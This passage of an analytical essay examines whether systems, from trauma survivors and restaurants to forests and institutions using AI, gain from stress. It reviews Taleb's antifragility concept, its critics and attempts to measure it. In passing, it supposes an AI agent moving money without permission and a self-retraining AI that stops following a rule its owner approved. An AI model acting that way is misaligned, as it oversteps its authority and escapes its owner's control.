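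In *Growth following adversity is rare*, Bonner, Hankin and colleagues (2025) followed 682 American children and adolescents for three years and had trained raters score the adversity instead of relying on the young people's own judgement. Adversity at the start was unrelated to later gains in self-control or emotional stability. Among those whose lives became harder during the study, 19% reported a meaningful gain in self-control, compared with 48% of those with little adversity. The gap was smaller in their parents' reports and could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that young people grow despite adversity and not because of it. A straight-line correlation can miss a benefit that appears only at low doses, so the study does not directly refute Seery and colleagues, but it does not support the idea that severe stress builds character. Bonner and colleagues think challenges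 may help when people can choose them, control them and opt out.

Much of the older evidence for benefits comes from research on post-traumatic growth, the positive change that comes from struggling with a crisis. In 1996, the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun published a questionnaire that asks survivors how they have changed, for example in their relationships or their appreciation of life. In many samples, more than half reported growth. In *The Foundations of Posttraumatic Growth* (2004), Calhoun and Tedeschi argued that these reports were not just wishful thinking, because the scores were unrelated to a measure of people's wish to look good, and friends and relatives often confirmed the changes. They conceded that reported growth could fade, and gave the example of a surfer who spent 18 hours lost at sea and announced a "whole new start" within hours of his rescue.

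*Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009) compared students' reports of growth after trauma with measured changes in them. Researchers measured students twice, two months apart, and identified 122 who had gone through a traumatic event in between. These students' scores on the growth questionnaire were generally unrelated to the change between the two measurements. Some growth may take longer than two months, but it still seems uncommon over longer periods. Bonner and colleagues cite a study of adults that found lasting growth in 11%.

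An organisation's report on what it learned from an incident has the same weakness as the questionnaire. The people who went through the incident describe their own improvement, often with no measurement from before the incident.

In *Antifragility and Growth Through Adversity*, Holton, Wright and colleagues (2026) reviewed research that applies Taleb's concept to people. They found 18 studies, in fields from health to leadership, and excluded 29 about non-human systems such as robots and supply chains. They are enthusiastic about the idea and emphasise stressors that people take on deliberately. But they report that empirical studies remain scarce, and they call for better measures, studies that follow people over time, and models that specify the dose, which people would need in order to know when to stop.

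### AI incidents as small doses

Cells repair damage automatically, but in an institution somebody has to notice the damage, find the cause, pay for a remedy and have the authority to impose it. If a hospital's AI system misreads a scan, for example, correcting the patient's record repairs only that case. The hospital becomes stronger if it adds a check that catches similar errors, but it may be unable to do so if the fault lies in a supplier's model that its staff cannot inspect or change. Without a means of repair, small incidents add up, as mutations do in mature sperm.

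Repair may also strengthen the people causing the harm. A weak countermeasure could stop a few fraudsters but show the rest how to get around it, much as a low dose of an anti-tumour drug can stimulate the tumour.

The second condition requires someone to keep the dose small. Toxicologists choose their doses and find the threshold by exceeding it in laboratory animals, which no one can do with a society. Attackers choose the size of an attack, and the size of an accident depends partly on how many people were relying on the system that failed. An AI developer that releases stronger systems gradually has some control over the dose, but most of those exposed are outside the company, and their thresholds differ. A loss that is minor for a large bank could close a small one. Exercises are closer to weightlifting than real incidents are, because they let an institution choose its own dose.

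The time available to recover depends on the stressor. A single chatbot scandal may leave an agency months to change its rules. The large number of software flaws now being discovered leaves much less time. Russell's finding about dose rate suggests that the same number of flaws, spread over a longer period, would do less damage and leave more time for careful work. People who lose their jobs may have no time to recover if AI keeps taking over the work they retrain for, and repeated unemployment seems to weaken people further each time.

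Whether the fourth condition holds depends on which defences an incident builds. A bank that responds to a deepfake fraud by training its staff to spot fake voices has prepared for a narrow threat, and better fakes may soon defeat the training. If it instead requires a second person to approve every large payment, the rule also works against forged emails, dishonest employees and AI agents that try to move money without permission.

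## How small failures can improve the whole

In hormesis, the damaged organism itself grows stronger. A whole can also gain from harm to its parts even if the parts gain nothing. A population can improve even if its damaged members never recover, because better members replace them. Small failures may also use up what would otherwise feed a larger one, as small fires use up dead wood.

### Selection among the parts

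Selection, the mechanism behind evolution, works only if the members of a population differ and the survivors pass on whatever helped them survive. Suppose an antibiotic kills all but 100 of a million bacteria, and those 100 survive because they carry a gene for resistance. After 14 doublings, there are more than a million bacteria again, nearly all resistant. The drug now has little effect on the population, although no individual bacterium became stronger and 999,900 died.

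Taleb and Douady call natural selection "particularly antifragile" because a volatile environment favours robust species over those whose advantage depends on particular conditions. *Antifragility and Tinkering in Biology (and in Business)* (Danchin, Binder and Noria, 2011) argues that when a collection of entities meets a serious challenge, one may do so well that it makes up for the collapse of others, and the collection may even end up better off than if nothing had happened. The collection must be large enough for a useful variant to turn up. One of the paper's examples is bacteria that evolved to feed on nylon, a material that did not exist until people made it.

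Danchin and colleagues' main proposal concerns bacteria that are not dividing, in which selection among cells has largely stopped. Some proteins have flexible regions where two of the building blocks, asparagine and aspartate, change chemically with age. As a result, copies of the same protein drift into different forms, and one of these forms may be useful under stress. The evidence is indirect. RNA polymerase, the large enzyme that copies genes into RNA, has kept some of these fast-ageing sites through evolution, even though replacing the enzyme takes a lot of the cell's resources. Danchin and colleagues reason that evolution would have removed the sites if their ageing only did damage. But the sites may help the enzyme in some other way, and no experiment in the paper shows aged cells coping better with stress than young ones.

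### Restaurants, aircraft and banks

Taleb also uses the restaurant example in a 2012 Wall Street Journal essay, where he writes that the quality of your next meal depends on how often restaurants fail. Farnam Street's *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility* reproduces the essay.

For restaurant closures to improve a town's restaurants overall, the town needs many restaurants, so that people can still eat out when one closes. The restaurants have to fail independently, or a single bad month could close them all. Someone must be able to take over the premises, staff and customers. New restaurants also have to adopt what made the survivors good, for instance by hiring their cooks or copying their menus. Finally, worse restaurants have to be more likely to close, because if closures were random, the survivors would be no better than the restaurants that closed.

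Shops seem to meet these conditions fairly well. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that virtually all the growth in US retail labour productivity in the 1990s came from productive new shops displacing much less productive ones. This is good evidence that selection raises productivity, but not that shocks do, since the pressure came from better competitors. A disproportionate share of the gain came from branches of large national chains replacing single-shop firms. Branches of one chain tend to share suppliers, software and management, so selection for productivity may have left fewer shops that fail independently of one another.

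Selection through failure can also be very slow. Suppose half of a hundred firms are careful and have a 2% chance of failing each year, while the other half are careless and have an 8% chance. About five fail in the first year, four of them careless. If copies of the surviving firms replace them, in proportion to the number of survivors of each type, the careful share rises from 50% to just under 52%. It takes 35 years to reach 90%, and about 127 firms fail along the way. If the careless firms could copy the careful ones' procedures, the trade could reach the same level in a year or two.

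Air travel and restaurants improve in different ways, although Taleb treats them as the same kind of case. Restaurants can improve as a group through selection, even if nobody knows why a particular one closed. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause, and airlines and manufacturers then change other aircraft. Learning from failure in this way requires far fewer failures than selection does.

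Taleb contrasts aviation with banking to show how errors spread. In the extracts in *Book Review*, he says that a crash in one plane does not involve the others, so the error stays confined. In a passage quoted by the blogger Taylor Pearson, he writes that each plane crash makes the next less likely, while "every bank crash makes the next one more likely". Debt links banks to one another. When a heavily indebted firm fails to repay, its lenders become reluctant to lend, and other borrowers who need to renew their loans get into trouble. Taleb points out that many technology firms failed in 2000 without dragging down the wider economy, because they had raised money by selling shares instead of borrowing.

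The contrast is less absolute than he makes it. A small bank can close without endangering any other if it owes little to them and its depositors get their money back. Aircraft can also share a fault. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the same automated system repeatedly forced their noses down. The first crash did not prevent the second, because the rest of the fleet kept flying with the same software. Whether an industry gains from a failure therefore depends on how much its members have in common and whether the repair reaches them in time.

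### A hundred firms with one supplier

Suppose a hundred firms each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of one another. Five fail on average. The chance that more than ten fail is about 1%, and the chance that all hundred fail is negligible.

Now suppose that none of the 100 firms would fail on its own, but they all depend on one supplier. The supplier has a 5% chance of failing each year, and if it fails, all the firms fail too. The expected loss is still five firms a year, but no firm fails in 95% of years and all 100 fail in the other 5%.

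The firms with a common supplier look safer most of the time. They have a 60% chance of going ten years without a failure, whereas at least one of the independent firms fails almost every year. But the firms can't learn from years without failures, and when the common supplier fails, they all fail with it, leaving no survivor to copy.

A hundred firms failing at once probably does more harm than the same number failing over twenty years, because customers have nowhere else to go. If the harm is the square of the number of firms that fail in a year, the expected harm is about 30 for the independent firms and 500 for those with a common supplier. A large supplier may well be more reliable than a small firm on its own, but it would have to cut its yearly chance of failure from 5% to about 0.3% to bring the expected harm down to 30.

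Many firms now use AI models from a handful of developers for customer service, programming or fraud checks. If a developer's service goes down, all its customers notice immediately, and some can switch to another model or go back to doing the work by hand. A hidden flaw is harder to deal with. If several banks screen loan applications with the same model, they may all make the same mistake for months because no bank gets a different result that would expose it. Taleb and Douady illustrate hidden risk with a population that lives on a single crop, whose harvests may look excellent until a disease reaches it.

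Spreading the hundred firms evenly over four suppliers would reduce the chance of a total failure to 1 in 160,000 a year if the suppliers failed independently. But AI models from different developers probably don't fail independently. Developers train them on much of the same text, and attackers can often reuse a trick that worked on one model against another. If all four models share a weakness, using four suppliers gives no more protection against it than using one.

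An advantage of relying on a common model is that a single repair can reach every customer within hours, while independent firms might take years to adopt it. This helps most when a fault appears in a few places first and the developer hears about it, but it helps little against an attacker who finds the flaw and uses it everywhere on the same day.

### How small fires prevent large ones

Dead wood, fallen needles and young trees build up on the floor of a dry forest. A small fire burns them off, and many older trees survive because their bark is thick. If firefighters put out every small fire, the fuel keeps building up, and the first fire they cannot control has enough of it to reach the treetops.

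Taleb often uses forest fires as an example, but his claim about them is too general. In an interview with The Global Observatory, he said that a forest left alone has fires that are "pretty much harmless", while repressing every fire leads to one that destroys the whole forest. In some cold, wet forests, however, large fires are naturally centuries apart. Fuel there is almost always plentiful and whether it burns depends on the weather, so putting out small fires makes much less difference.

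Putting out small fires can increase the total damage when unburned fuel builds up. Suppose fuel grows by one unit a year, a fire burns all of it, and the damage is the square of the amount burned. A fire every five years does 25 units of damage, or 100 over twenty years. If firefighters put out the first three fires but fail to stop the fourth, it burns twenty years' fuel and does 400 units of damage. If fuel did not build up and every fire did 25 units of damage, putting out the first three would save 75 units without making the fourth worse.

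So small fires prevent a large one only because they burn the fuel it would have consumed. Even then, in the first version of the example, putting out the small fires is the better policy if the chance of the large one is below 25%. Clearing the fuel by hand, or burning it on a damp day with a fire crew standing by, may be better than either putting out the small fires or letting them burn.

### Lakes, fisheries and quiet regimes

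Suppressing fluctuations can be dangerous even without a build-up of fuel. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) simulated a lake, a fishery and a cattle range, each of which can collapse into a worse state that is hard to recover from. In each simulation, a manager tried to reduce variation over the next few years, which makes planning easier for people who depend on the ecosystem.

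The lake was a model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which stays clear while less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre flows in each year. Above 1.84 grams, it settles into a murky state with algal blooms. In the model, a manager at a sewage plant adjusted its discharge slightly to offset recent shocks. Swings in water quality that lasted less than about six years became smaller, but longer swings became larger, and the lake left its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it did without these adjustments.

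Long swings are more dangerous because the bad years come one after another. Suppose a fish stock loses 10 tonnes in each of three bad years and gains 10 tonnes in each of three good years. If good and bad years alternate, the stock never falls more than 10 tonnes below its starting level. If the bad years all come first, it falls 30 tonnes below, which may be too low for the fish to recover. Yet the second sequence looks smoother from year to year, because conditions change only once.

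The simulated fishery collapsed at a lower rate of fishing when the manager smoothed the catch. Smoothing also raised the average catch slightly, which would account for some of the damage. But the fish also collapsed earlier in another version, where the manager smoothed the environmental shocks and left the rate of fishing alone. On the cattle range, grass gave way to woody plants at a lower density of cattle when the amount of grass was smoothed.

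Engineers know of a related effect in linear control systems, where reducing variation at some timescales increases it at others. Carpenter and colleagues note that no equally complete theory exists for ecosystems, and that their own results come from a small family of models. They argue for tolerating variation only within a range that managers believe to be safe. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2015) adds that people should not stop managing natural resources because of these findings, and quotes Carpenter in favour of trying alternatives "that seem sensible and safe".

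Smoothing out variation also removes information. Managers learn how an ecosystem behaves by seeing it under different conditions, and variation often increases as a collapse approaches, so suppressing it may also hide the warning. An AI developer could make the same mistake by blocking each bad answer as users report it. The number of complaints would stay low even if the underlying model were getting worse, so it would no longer be a useful measure of the model's condition.

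*The Black Swan of Cairo* (2011), by Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth, applied a similar argument to governments. According to Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility*, a reader's notes on the essay, they argued that artificially suppressing volatility makes systems extremely fragile while they show no visible risk. Their main cases were the Arab uprisings of 2011 and the financial crisis that preceded them. Commentators first attributed the riots in Tunisia and Egypt to rising food and commodity prices. Taleb and Blyth compared this to blaming a sand pile's collapse on the last grain instead of the pile's structure, which in this case they saw as the stifling and unpopular dictatorships.

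The financial half of the argument is easier to test, because it concerns debt, which can be counted before a crisis. Taleb blames Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, for smoothing out downturns with cheap money, which encouraged borrowing. Political grievance is much harder to measure, and a theory that treats calm as a sign of hidden danger can explain any revolution afterwards. Many calm countries stay calm for generations. Some are calm because their governments deal with complaints, but in others the police silence the people who complain, and the grievances remain.

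In *The Calm Before the Storm*, Taleb and Treverton (2015) proposed that the best predictor of a country's future stability is recent moderate volatility, not a long period of calm. To test this, researchers would have to classify countries as moderately volatile or calm in advance, then count later upheavals in both groups, including the calm countries that stayed calm.

### Would preventing small AI incidents store up a larger one?

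The analogy with fire holds only if something builds up between AI incidents, a small incident reduces it, and it would make a larger incident worse.

Dependence is the most plausible candidate for what builds up when an AI system goes years without failing. After several years without trouble, a hospital that uses an AI system to check drug doses might stop having pharmacists check them too, and later employ fewer pharmacists. A failure in the first year would have affected a few patients and left the pharmacists in place. The same failure in the tenth year could affect every ward, with nobody available to take over, even though the fault itself may be no worse.

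Undiscovered software flaws can also build up because programmers keep adding code. An attack that leads to a repair removes a flaw, but researchers can remove flaws just as well without waiting for an attack.

So it matters how people prevent the incident. If the hospital's pharmacists quietly correct the system's errors and never report them, they protect their own patients, but the fault remains and the supplier sells the system to fifty more hospitals. If they report the errors and the supplier repairs the system, they have prevented the incident and removed its cause. A rule requiring the hospital to keep enough pharmacists to work without the system would limit how dependent it becomes, also without harming anyone.

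A small incident may not reduce the build-up. A fire burns fuel without anyone having to learn from it, but an outage reduces dependence on AI only if people respond by keeping alternatives. If they just restart the system, the outage does harm without reducing their dependence. Some dangers, such as an AI system that could help someone design a biological weapon, do not arise from such a build-up at all.

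It would be evidence of stored-up risk if organisations with long incident-free records cut back their alternatives further, and later suffered larger failures, than similar organisations that had small incidents. A large failure after a long calm is not enough evidence, because rare failures usually follow long calms even when the risk has not changed.

### Who fails, and what nobody can replace

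Taleb acknowledges that the failures that improve the whole harm its parts. He proposes treating ruined entrepreneurs much as societies treat dead soldiers. *Antifragile by Nassim Nicholas Taleb*, a set of reading notes, includes his message for an imagined National Entrepreneur Day, in which he tells entrepreneurs that most of them will fail, impoverished and without respect, and thanks them for the risks they take. This gratitude does not repay their debts, just as a better AI system at one hospital does not help patients who died because of a faulty one elsewhere.

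Whether a part is replaceable also depends on who is judging. When a restaurant fails, diners have a replacement within weeks, but an owner who put a lifetime's savings into the old one does not. An assessment of whether a trade gained from failures should therefore include the losses of those who left it, which productivity figures for the remaining firms omit.

Selection cannot improve civilisation the way it improves restaurants, because there is only one civilisation. If it fails, no better-run rival takes over its territory and copies its successful habits. Danchin and colleagues observe that huge numbers of new life forms flourish after mass extinctions. Life on Earth gained new species this way, but the species that died out did not benefit, and neither would humanity if a catastrophe ended it.

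Selection can still work inside a system that has no rivals. *Multiscale information processing in the immune system* describes how the body multiplies the immune cells that respond best to an infection and eliminates less effective ones. A patient who survives the infection is then better protected against it. In the same way, a society can let firms, agencies and cities try different ways of using AI, then copy those that work well and drop those that work badly.

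Countries can also learn from each other's failures, though there are only about two hundred of them and they are far from independent. For example, one country may learn from another's failed rules on AI in schools, because the failure mostly stays within the other country's borders. But if a country's rules allow the release of an AI system that spreads across the internet and attacks power grids, other countries suffer too, and perhaps none will be able to use the lesson.

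## Whether antifragility is one coherent concept

Taleb counts muscles, bacteria, restaurants and financial options as antifragile, although they gain from stress in quite different ways. The concept could still be coherent. "Waterproof" covers waxed cotton, rubber and tightly woven nylon, which keep water out in different ways, because it describes only how a material responds to water. Critics doubt that "antifragile" is as well defined, arguing that its meaning shifts between examples, that resilience researchers already had the idea, and that people apply the word only once they know what survived.

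### Falkenstein's charge of equivocation

In *Antifragility is just Hormesis (to the extent it works)* (2019), Eric Falkenstein accuses Taleb of equivocating, or changing the meaning of a key word in the course of an argument. He writes that the examples people remember are bones that thicken under load and children who tolerate peanuts because they ate them early, both of which are cases of hormesis.

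Taleb formally defines antifragility in terms of convexity, the property that makes a financial option valuable. *Book Review* gives the example of paying $1 for the right to buy oil at $10 next year, when oil costs $10 today. The owner uses the right only if the price rises. If next year's price is equally likely to be $9 or $11, the option brings in 50 cents on average, which is less than it cost. If the price is equally likely to be $5 or $15, it brings in $2.50 on average. The owner gains from wider price swings, but neither the owner nor the oil becomes stronger.

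Falkenstein explains the difference in traders' terms. Hormesis resembles a modest positive beta, the slope of an asset's response to the market, whereas Taleb's definition is about gamma, which measures how sharply that response curves. Falkenstein also argues that evolution is not a direct example of convexity. The animals that survive a drought are merely robust, because of hormesis, and their descendants take over the territory of those that died. The population's later success looks like convexity from outside, though no individual animal responded convexly to the drought.

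Falkenstein concludes that exercise and immunity make the theory convincing, but that the theory then recommends something different, collecting options. He considers this bad advice because options are usually overpriced. Funds that profit from rising volatility, for example, have tended to lose money over the long run. Taleb argues in the book that the best options are free or nearly free, as when the Greek philosopher Thales cheaply secured the use of presses before a bumper harvest. Falkenstein doubts that owners of presses would be so careless today. In the oil example, a seller who expected a price of either $5 or $15 would charge at least $2.50 for the option, and the buyer's average gain would disappear.

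The objection about price does not make the concept incoherent, but it affects claims about institutions. For example, a hospital that keeps spare staff in case its software fails has something like an option, and pays for it every month in wages.

### What Taleb's mathematics answers

Taleb replies directly to Falkenstein in *Smear Campaign Superspreaders* that his book cites the 1888 discovery of hormesis and explains how he generalises it into convexity. This answers Falkenstein's jibe that Taleb thinks he invented hormesis, but it does not show that bones and peanuts are examples of the general rule.

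Taleb gave a fuller defence in *'Antifragility' as a mathematical idea*, a letter to Nature answering a review by the science writer Michael Shermer. He again equates antifragility with a convex response. He writes that to classify something, one needs to know only whether it is "accelerating towards harm or benefit", without needing its history, its statistics or predictions of rare events.

If Taleb is right, "antifragile" describes a response regardless of its cause, much as "waterproof" does. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) uses the word for any response that is convex over a particular range. This concept is coherent, and it can include evolution, because a population can respond convexly even if its members don't. Falkenstein's title is also too sweeping, because selection can improve a population without hormesis. For example, bacteria that survive an antibiotic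 because they carry a resistance gene did not need a small dose to strengthen them.

The popular examples are harder to defend. Evidence that exercise is better for muscles than bed rest does not show that muscles respond convexly. A response can be hormetic without being convex, as the inverted-U example showed. A convex response can also do harm at every dose, as in the square-root example, so Taleb is wrong to write that convexity "leads to more benefit than harm".

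People use "antifragile" to claim either that a system does better when a given amount of stress arrives unevenly, or that it does better with the stress than without it. Taleb's mathematics is about the first claim. The hope that AI incidents will strengthen society depends on the second, which requires separate evidence.

Taleb is right that the definition does not depend on data, but applying it usually does. A bank can calculate its losses from the terms of its contracts, but a doctor needs trials to learn how patients respond to a drug. Shermer was asking about companies and countries, whose losses can't be calculated from contracts either.

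### Whether resilience already covers it

For decades before Taleb's book, researchers had studied how systems adapt to disturbance. *Ecosystem antifragility* (Equihua, Espinosa Aldama and colleagues, 2020) reports that stability and resilience have at least 163 definitions in ecology alone. "Engineering resilience" is the speed at which a system returns to equilibrium. "Ecological resilience", which the ecologist C. S. Holling introduced, is its capacity to absorb a disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure and identity. A forest in which different trees grow back after a storm can be resilient in this second sense, even though it never returns to its earlier state.

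"Graceful extensibility", a term from the resilience engineer David Woods, is closer to antifragility. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse when events push a system past its limits. A gracefully extensible system can "extend its capacity to adapt when surprise events challenge its boundaries", according to a definition quoted in the software engineering blog post *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021). The post describes on-call engineers who improvise to restore a service after a failure that the software cannot handle and no written procedure covers. If the engineers count as part of the system, the system has extended its own limits. Woods argues in an Increment interview, *Dr. David D. Woods*, that every system needs this ability in order to last, because changes in the world will eventually expose its limits.

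One reader of the blog post commented that graceful extensibility is "exactly" what Taleb calls antifragility. The two overlap, but a system can have either without the other. Engineers who restore a failed service extend its limits temporarily, but the service gains only if they also add something, such as a new procedure or a spare connection, that makes the next failure rarer or milder. Conversely, an oil option gains from swings in the oil price but cannot adapt to anything outside its contract.

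Some definitions of resilience already include improvement. *On Resilient Behaviors in Computational Systems and Environments* (2015) finds them in research on societies and the ecosystems they depend on, which can evolve to fit their surroundings better. The paper still treats antifragile systems as a separate class because they change their own identity, and notes that they are not necessarily more resilient. It also warns that an antifragile computer system may drift from its specification. For example, an AI system that retrains itself on its mistakes could become more accurate on average but stop following a rule its owner had approved.

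Antifragility sets a stricter test than most definitions of resilience, because full recovery is not enough. Resilience researchers could apply the same test without Taleb's word, but they would have to say which of their many definitions they meant.

Terje Aven, a specialist in risk analysis, is more favourable. In *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications* (2015), he argues that the concept makes an important contribution by drawing attention to how risk and performance change over time. Some variation, uncertainty and risk now may be necessary for high performance later. For example, a port with automated cranes might let its operators run them by hand one day a month. This reduces output somewhat and causes a few minor knocks, so an analyst who looked only at this year's losses would advise against it, missing that it keeps people able to work the cranes when the software fails.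 Aven's argument doesn't depend on convexity, and it doesn't settle how much variation is worth having.

### Explanations after the fact

Shermer's main worry in *Creative Resilience* (2012) was hindsight in Taleb's argument. Taleb argues that size is a weakness in times of stress, citing failed corporate mergers and the extinction of the mammoths. Shermer replies that many large mammals are doing well, as are Apple and Google. No outcome could refute the theory if large things that fail count as evidence for it and those that survive are treated as exceptions.

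A similar problem arises in archaeology. *Towards an antifragility framework in past human–environment dynamics* applies the concept to farmers on the coast of Peru before the Spanish conquest, who adapted to highly variable conditions. The paper reasonably objects that scholars usually describe past societies as either collapsing or proving resilient, and that both descriptions treat stress as purely harmful. But to show that variability helped these farmers, archaeologists would have to compare them with farmers in similar valleys with steadier conditions, and include the valleys that people abandoned.

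Whether a system has gained from a stressor can also depend on when one looks. Suppose a bank loses $5 million in a fraud, then introduces checks that save it $1 million a year. After three years it is $2 million worse off, and after ten years it is $5 million better off. But if the bank would have introduced the same checks three years later anyway, the fraud led to only $3 million in extra savings, and the bank will always be at least $2 million worse off.

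Whose gain one measures matters just as much. *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems* (Sontag, 2024) defines antifragility separately for those who want a quantity to rise and those who want it to fall. Suppose a tumour grows by 10% a week without treatment, shrinks by 6% at a dose of 1 and shrinks by 10% at a dose of 2. If doses of 0 and 2 alternate, the growth rates average zero, whereas a steady dose of 1 shrinks the tumour by 6% a week. The response is convex, so uneven treatment benefits the tumour rather than the patient. Similarly, a market for stolen data might gain from a run of security failures that harms everyone else.

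### Attempts to measure antifragility

Researchers can guard against hindsight by choosing the measure before they look at the result. Pineda, Kim and Gershenson (2018) did this in *A Novel Antifragility Measure Based on Satisfaction*, using random Boolean networks, simple models of how genes switch one another on and off. Each network had 100 nodes, each either on or off, and a node's next state depended on the current states of a few other nodes. The researchers flipped randomly chosen nodes and measured antifragility by multiplying the size of this disturbance by the resulting change in "satisfaction", meaning how far the network achieves its goal.

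For the goal, they chose a balance between change and regularity:

C = 4E(1 − E)

Here E runs from 0, if no node ever changes, to 1, if every node is on exactly half the time. C is highest when E is 0.5. Networks in which each node depends on one or two others gained from moderate disturbance. Those with two inputs per node began to lose once the researchers flipped more than about 20 nodes at every step. Networks with three or more inputs per node never gained. The one-input networks gained most, partly because they started with the lowest C.

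Pineda and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of goal is arbitrary, and a different goal can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose flipping 20 of the 100 nodes at every step raises E from 0.1 to 0.4. C then rises from 0.36 to 0.96, and the network gains 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. If the goal were regularity alone, 1 − E, satisfaction would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and the network would lose 0.06. The wiring stays the same throughout, so the network is not learning. It scores better while the disturbance lasts because the disturbance supplies change that the network lacked.

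The researchers also tried the measure on seven models of real biological networks. A network of immune cells scored as the most antifragile, which they attribute to its environment being the most variable. That may be true, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. A stronger test would first rank the environments by variability, then use that ranking to predict the scores.

Equihua and colleagues propose using the same measure for ecosystems, with data on how species or other features change over time. They also suggest a simpler sign of antifragility, a distribution of outcomes with a long tail on the high side. They take this idea from a study of patients. In healthy people, heart rate had such a tail while blood pressure varied symmetrically, which suggests that the heart was absorbing shocks to keep blood pressure steady. In people with long-standing diabetes, heart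 rate lacked this tail and blood pressure had one on the low side. Equihua and colleagues admit that it may be hard to find such pairs of variables in ecosystems, and that other processes might also skew the data.

Axenie, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Applied Antifragility in Natural Systems*, go further and argue that the tails of the outcomes reveal whether a response is convex, even if nobody can measure the response itself. Their demonstration assumes that the stressor varies symmetrically around its mean. If nine incidents have size 1, a tenth has size 11, and harm is proportional to size, the outcomes have a long tail of losses. That tail would count as a sign of fragility, although the response is a straight line. AI incidents are probably lopsided in the same way, with many minor ones and a few very serious ones, so a tail of large losses would not establish the shape of society's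 response.

Alatorre, Gershenson and Mateos (2020), in *Stocks and Cryptocurrencies*, applied a related measure to the prices of more than 7,000 US stocks. They multiplied each stock's price change by the size of the disturbance in the market at the time, then averaged the results. The data left out every company that had disappeared from the market before the end of 2017, which ought to have favoured antifragility. Even so, the best performers mostly scored as robust, and the most extreme scores in both directions belonged to new or rarely traded stocks. However, the measure gives a positive score to a stock that rises by the same amount every day, even though market disturbances make no difference to it. Correcting this would require comparing the stock's rise in disturbed periods with its rise in calm ones.

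*Antifragility in complex dynamical systems* (Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues, 2024), a review in npj Complexity, keeps convexity as the common test and distinguishes three types of antifragility by their source. Intrinsic antifragility comes from the shape of a system's own response. Inherited antifragility comes from how outside signals alter the system, and its biological counterpart is evolution in a mixed population. Induced antifragility comes from a controller that steers the system into a range where it gains from variability, such as a doctor who alternates high doses with breaks depending on how a tumour responds.

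This classification is useful for institutions because an induced gain lasts only as long as the controller does. If a bank gets better at stopping fraud because a team rewrites the bank's detection rules after each attack, the gains will stop when the bank disbands the team. The review's preprint, *Antifragility as a complex system's response to perturbations, volatility, and time* (2023), adds that researchers must define a system's environment and objectives before asking whether it is antifragile, and that different performance measures can still lead to different conclusions.

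### A claim that can be tested

A usable claim of antifragility specifies which system gains, from which stressor, on what measure, within what range and period, and by what mechanism. The gain is relative to what would have happened without the stressor. "Society gains from AI incidents" identifies the system and the stressor only broadly, and it omits the measure, range, period and mechanism.

| | "Society gains from AI incidents" | A claim about hospitals |
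|---|---|---|
| System | Could mean firms, governments or the public | Hospitals in one region that use the same AI tool to write discharge summaries |
| Measure | Not stated | Wrong drug doses per 10,000 summaries, in random audits |
| Stressor | Anything from a fake video to a fatal crash | A wrong dose that staff notice in a summary |
| Range | Not stated | Errors that injure nobody, and few enough for staff to investigate each one |
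| Period | Not stated | The two years after the first error |
| Mechanism | Could be any of the four | Learning: staff report the error and the supplier corrects the tool |

The claim about hospitals could turn out to be false. If wrong doses fell just as fast in a similar region where the tool had made no such errors, the errors would not have caused the hospitals' improvement.

The period over which a gain is measured matters because the gain may fade. Holton and colleagues leave open whether antifragility in people is a temporary state, a lasting trait or a process. A similar question applies to hospitals, where staff may check summaries carefully for six months after an error and then stop.

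The right policy depends on the mechanism. If hospitals improve by selection, the region should let them try several tools and drop the worst. If they improve by learning, they need people to investigate errors, and they might learn as much from an error found in testing as from one found on a ward. If the response is merely convex, the errors may only do harm, and the region should prevent them.

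Proving many claims like this one would still not show whether society gains overall. Hospitals might make fewer dosing errors while voice-cloning fraud increases and translators lose their jobs. Someone would have to decide how much each change matters, and a patient and a translator may well disagree.

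## What accidents and disasters did to organisations and societies

Researchers have studied whether shocks leave organisations and societies better off than they would otherwise have been, using decades of accident records from mining companies, airlines and space agencies, and economists' similar records of storms and factory closures. After an accident, organisations often seem to become safer for a few years, mainly against the same kind of accident. The evidence that whole regions or countries gain from shocks is much weaker.

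### Coal mines, rockets and airlines

Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) covers American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. Its sample had 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to a summary by BYU, Madsen's university. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years. The effect then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. After a minor accident, the chance of a fatal one was 7% lower for one year.

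These percentages are reductions in a risk that was already very small. A typical mine had about a 0.4% chance of a fatal accident each year, or one every 250 years. At that rate, an 85% reduction over two years prevents about one fatal accident for every 150 mines that have already had one. A 7% reduction for one year prevents about one fatal accident for every 3,600 minor ones. Mines that have accidents are probably more dangerous than average, but even at ten times the average risk, it would take about 360 minor accidents to prevent one fatal accident. Mines should learn from minor accidents that happen anyway, but allowing accidents in order to learn from them would do more harm than good.

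A fatal accident at one mine also lowered the chance of one at any other American mine by 2.5% to 3%. The country had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so if that reduction lasted a year, it would prevent roughly one of them. Most of the benefit would then go to miners at other mines. This estimate is less reliable than the one for individual mines, because every American mine could learn from the same accidents, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

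Madsen's data could not show why the mines became safer. He suspects that a death reminds people to follow procedures they already have. If so, the mines became safer more because people paid attention than because they learned something new.

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared the effects of failure and success on organisations that launch spacecraft. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, gives the main figures. Of more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 failed, and organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure and 34% of what they had learned from a success. At that rate, 56% of the lesson from a failure would remain after five years. These percentages are estimates from a statistical model that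 gives older launches less weight, not direct measurements of knowledge.

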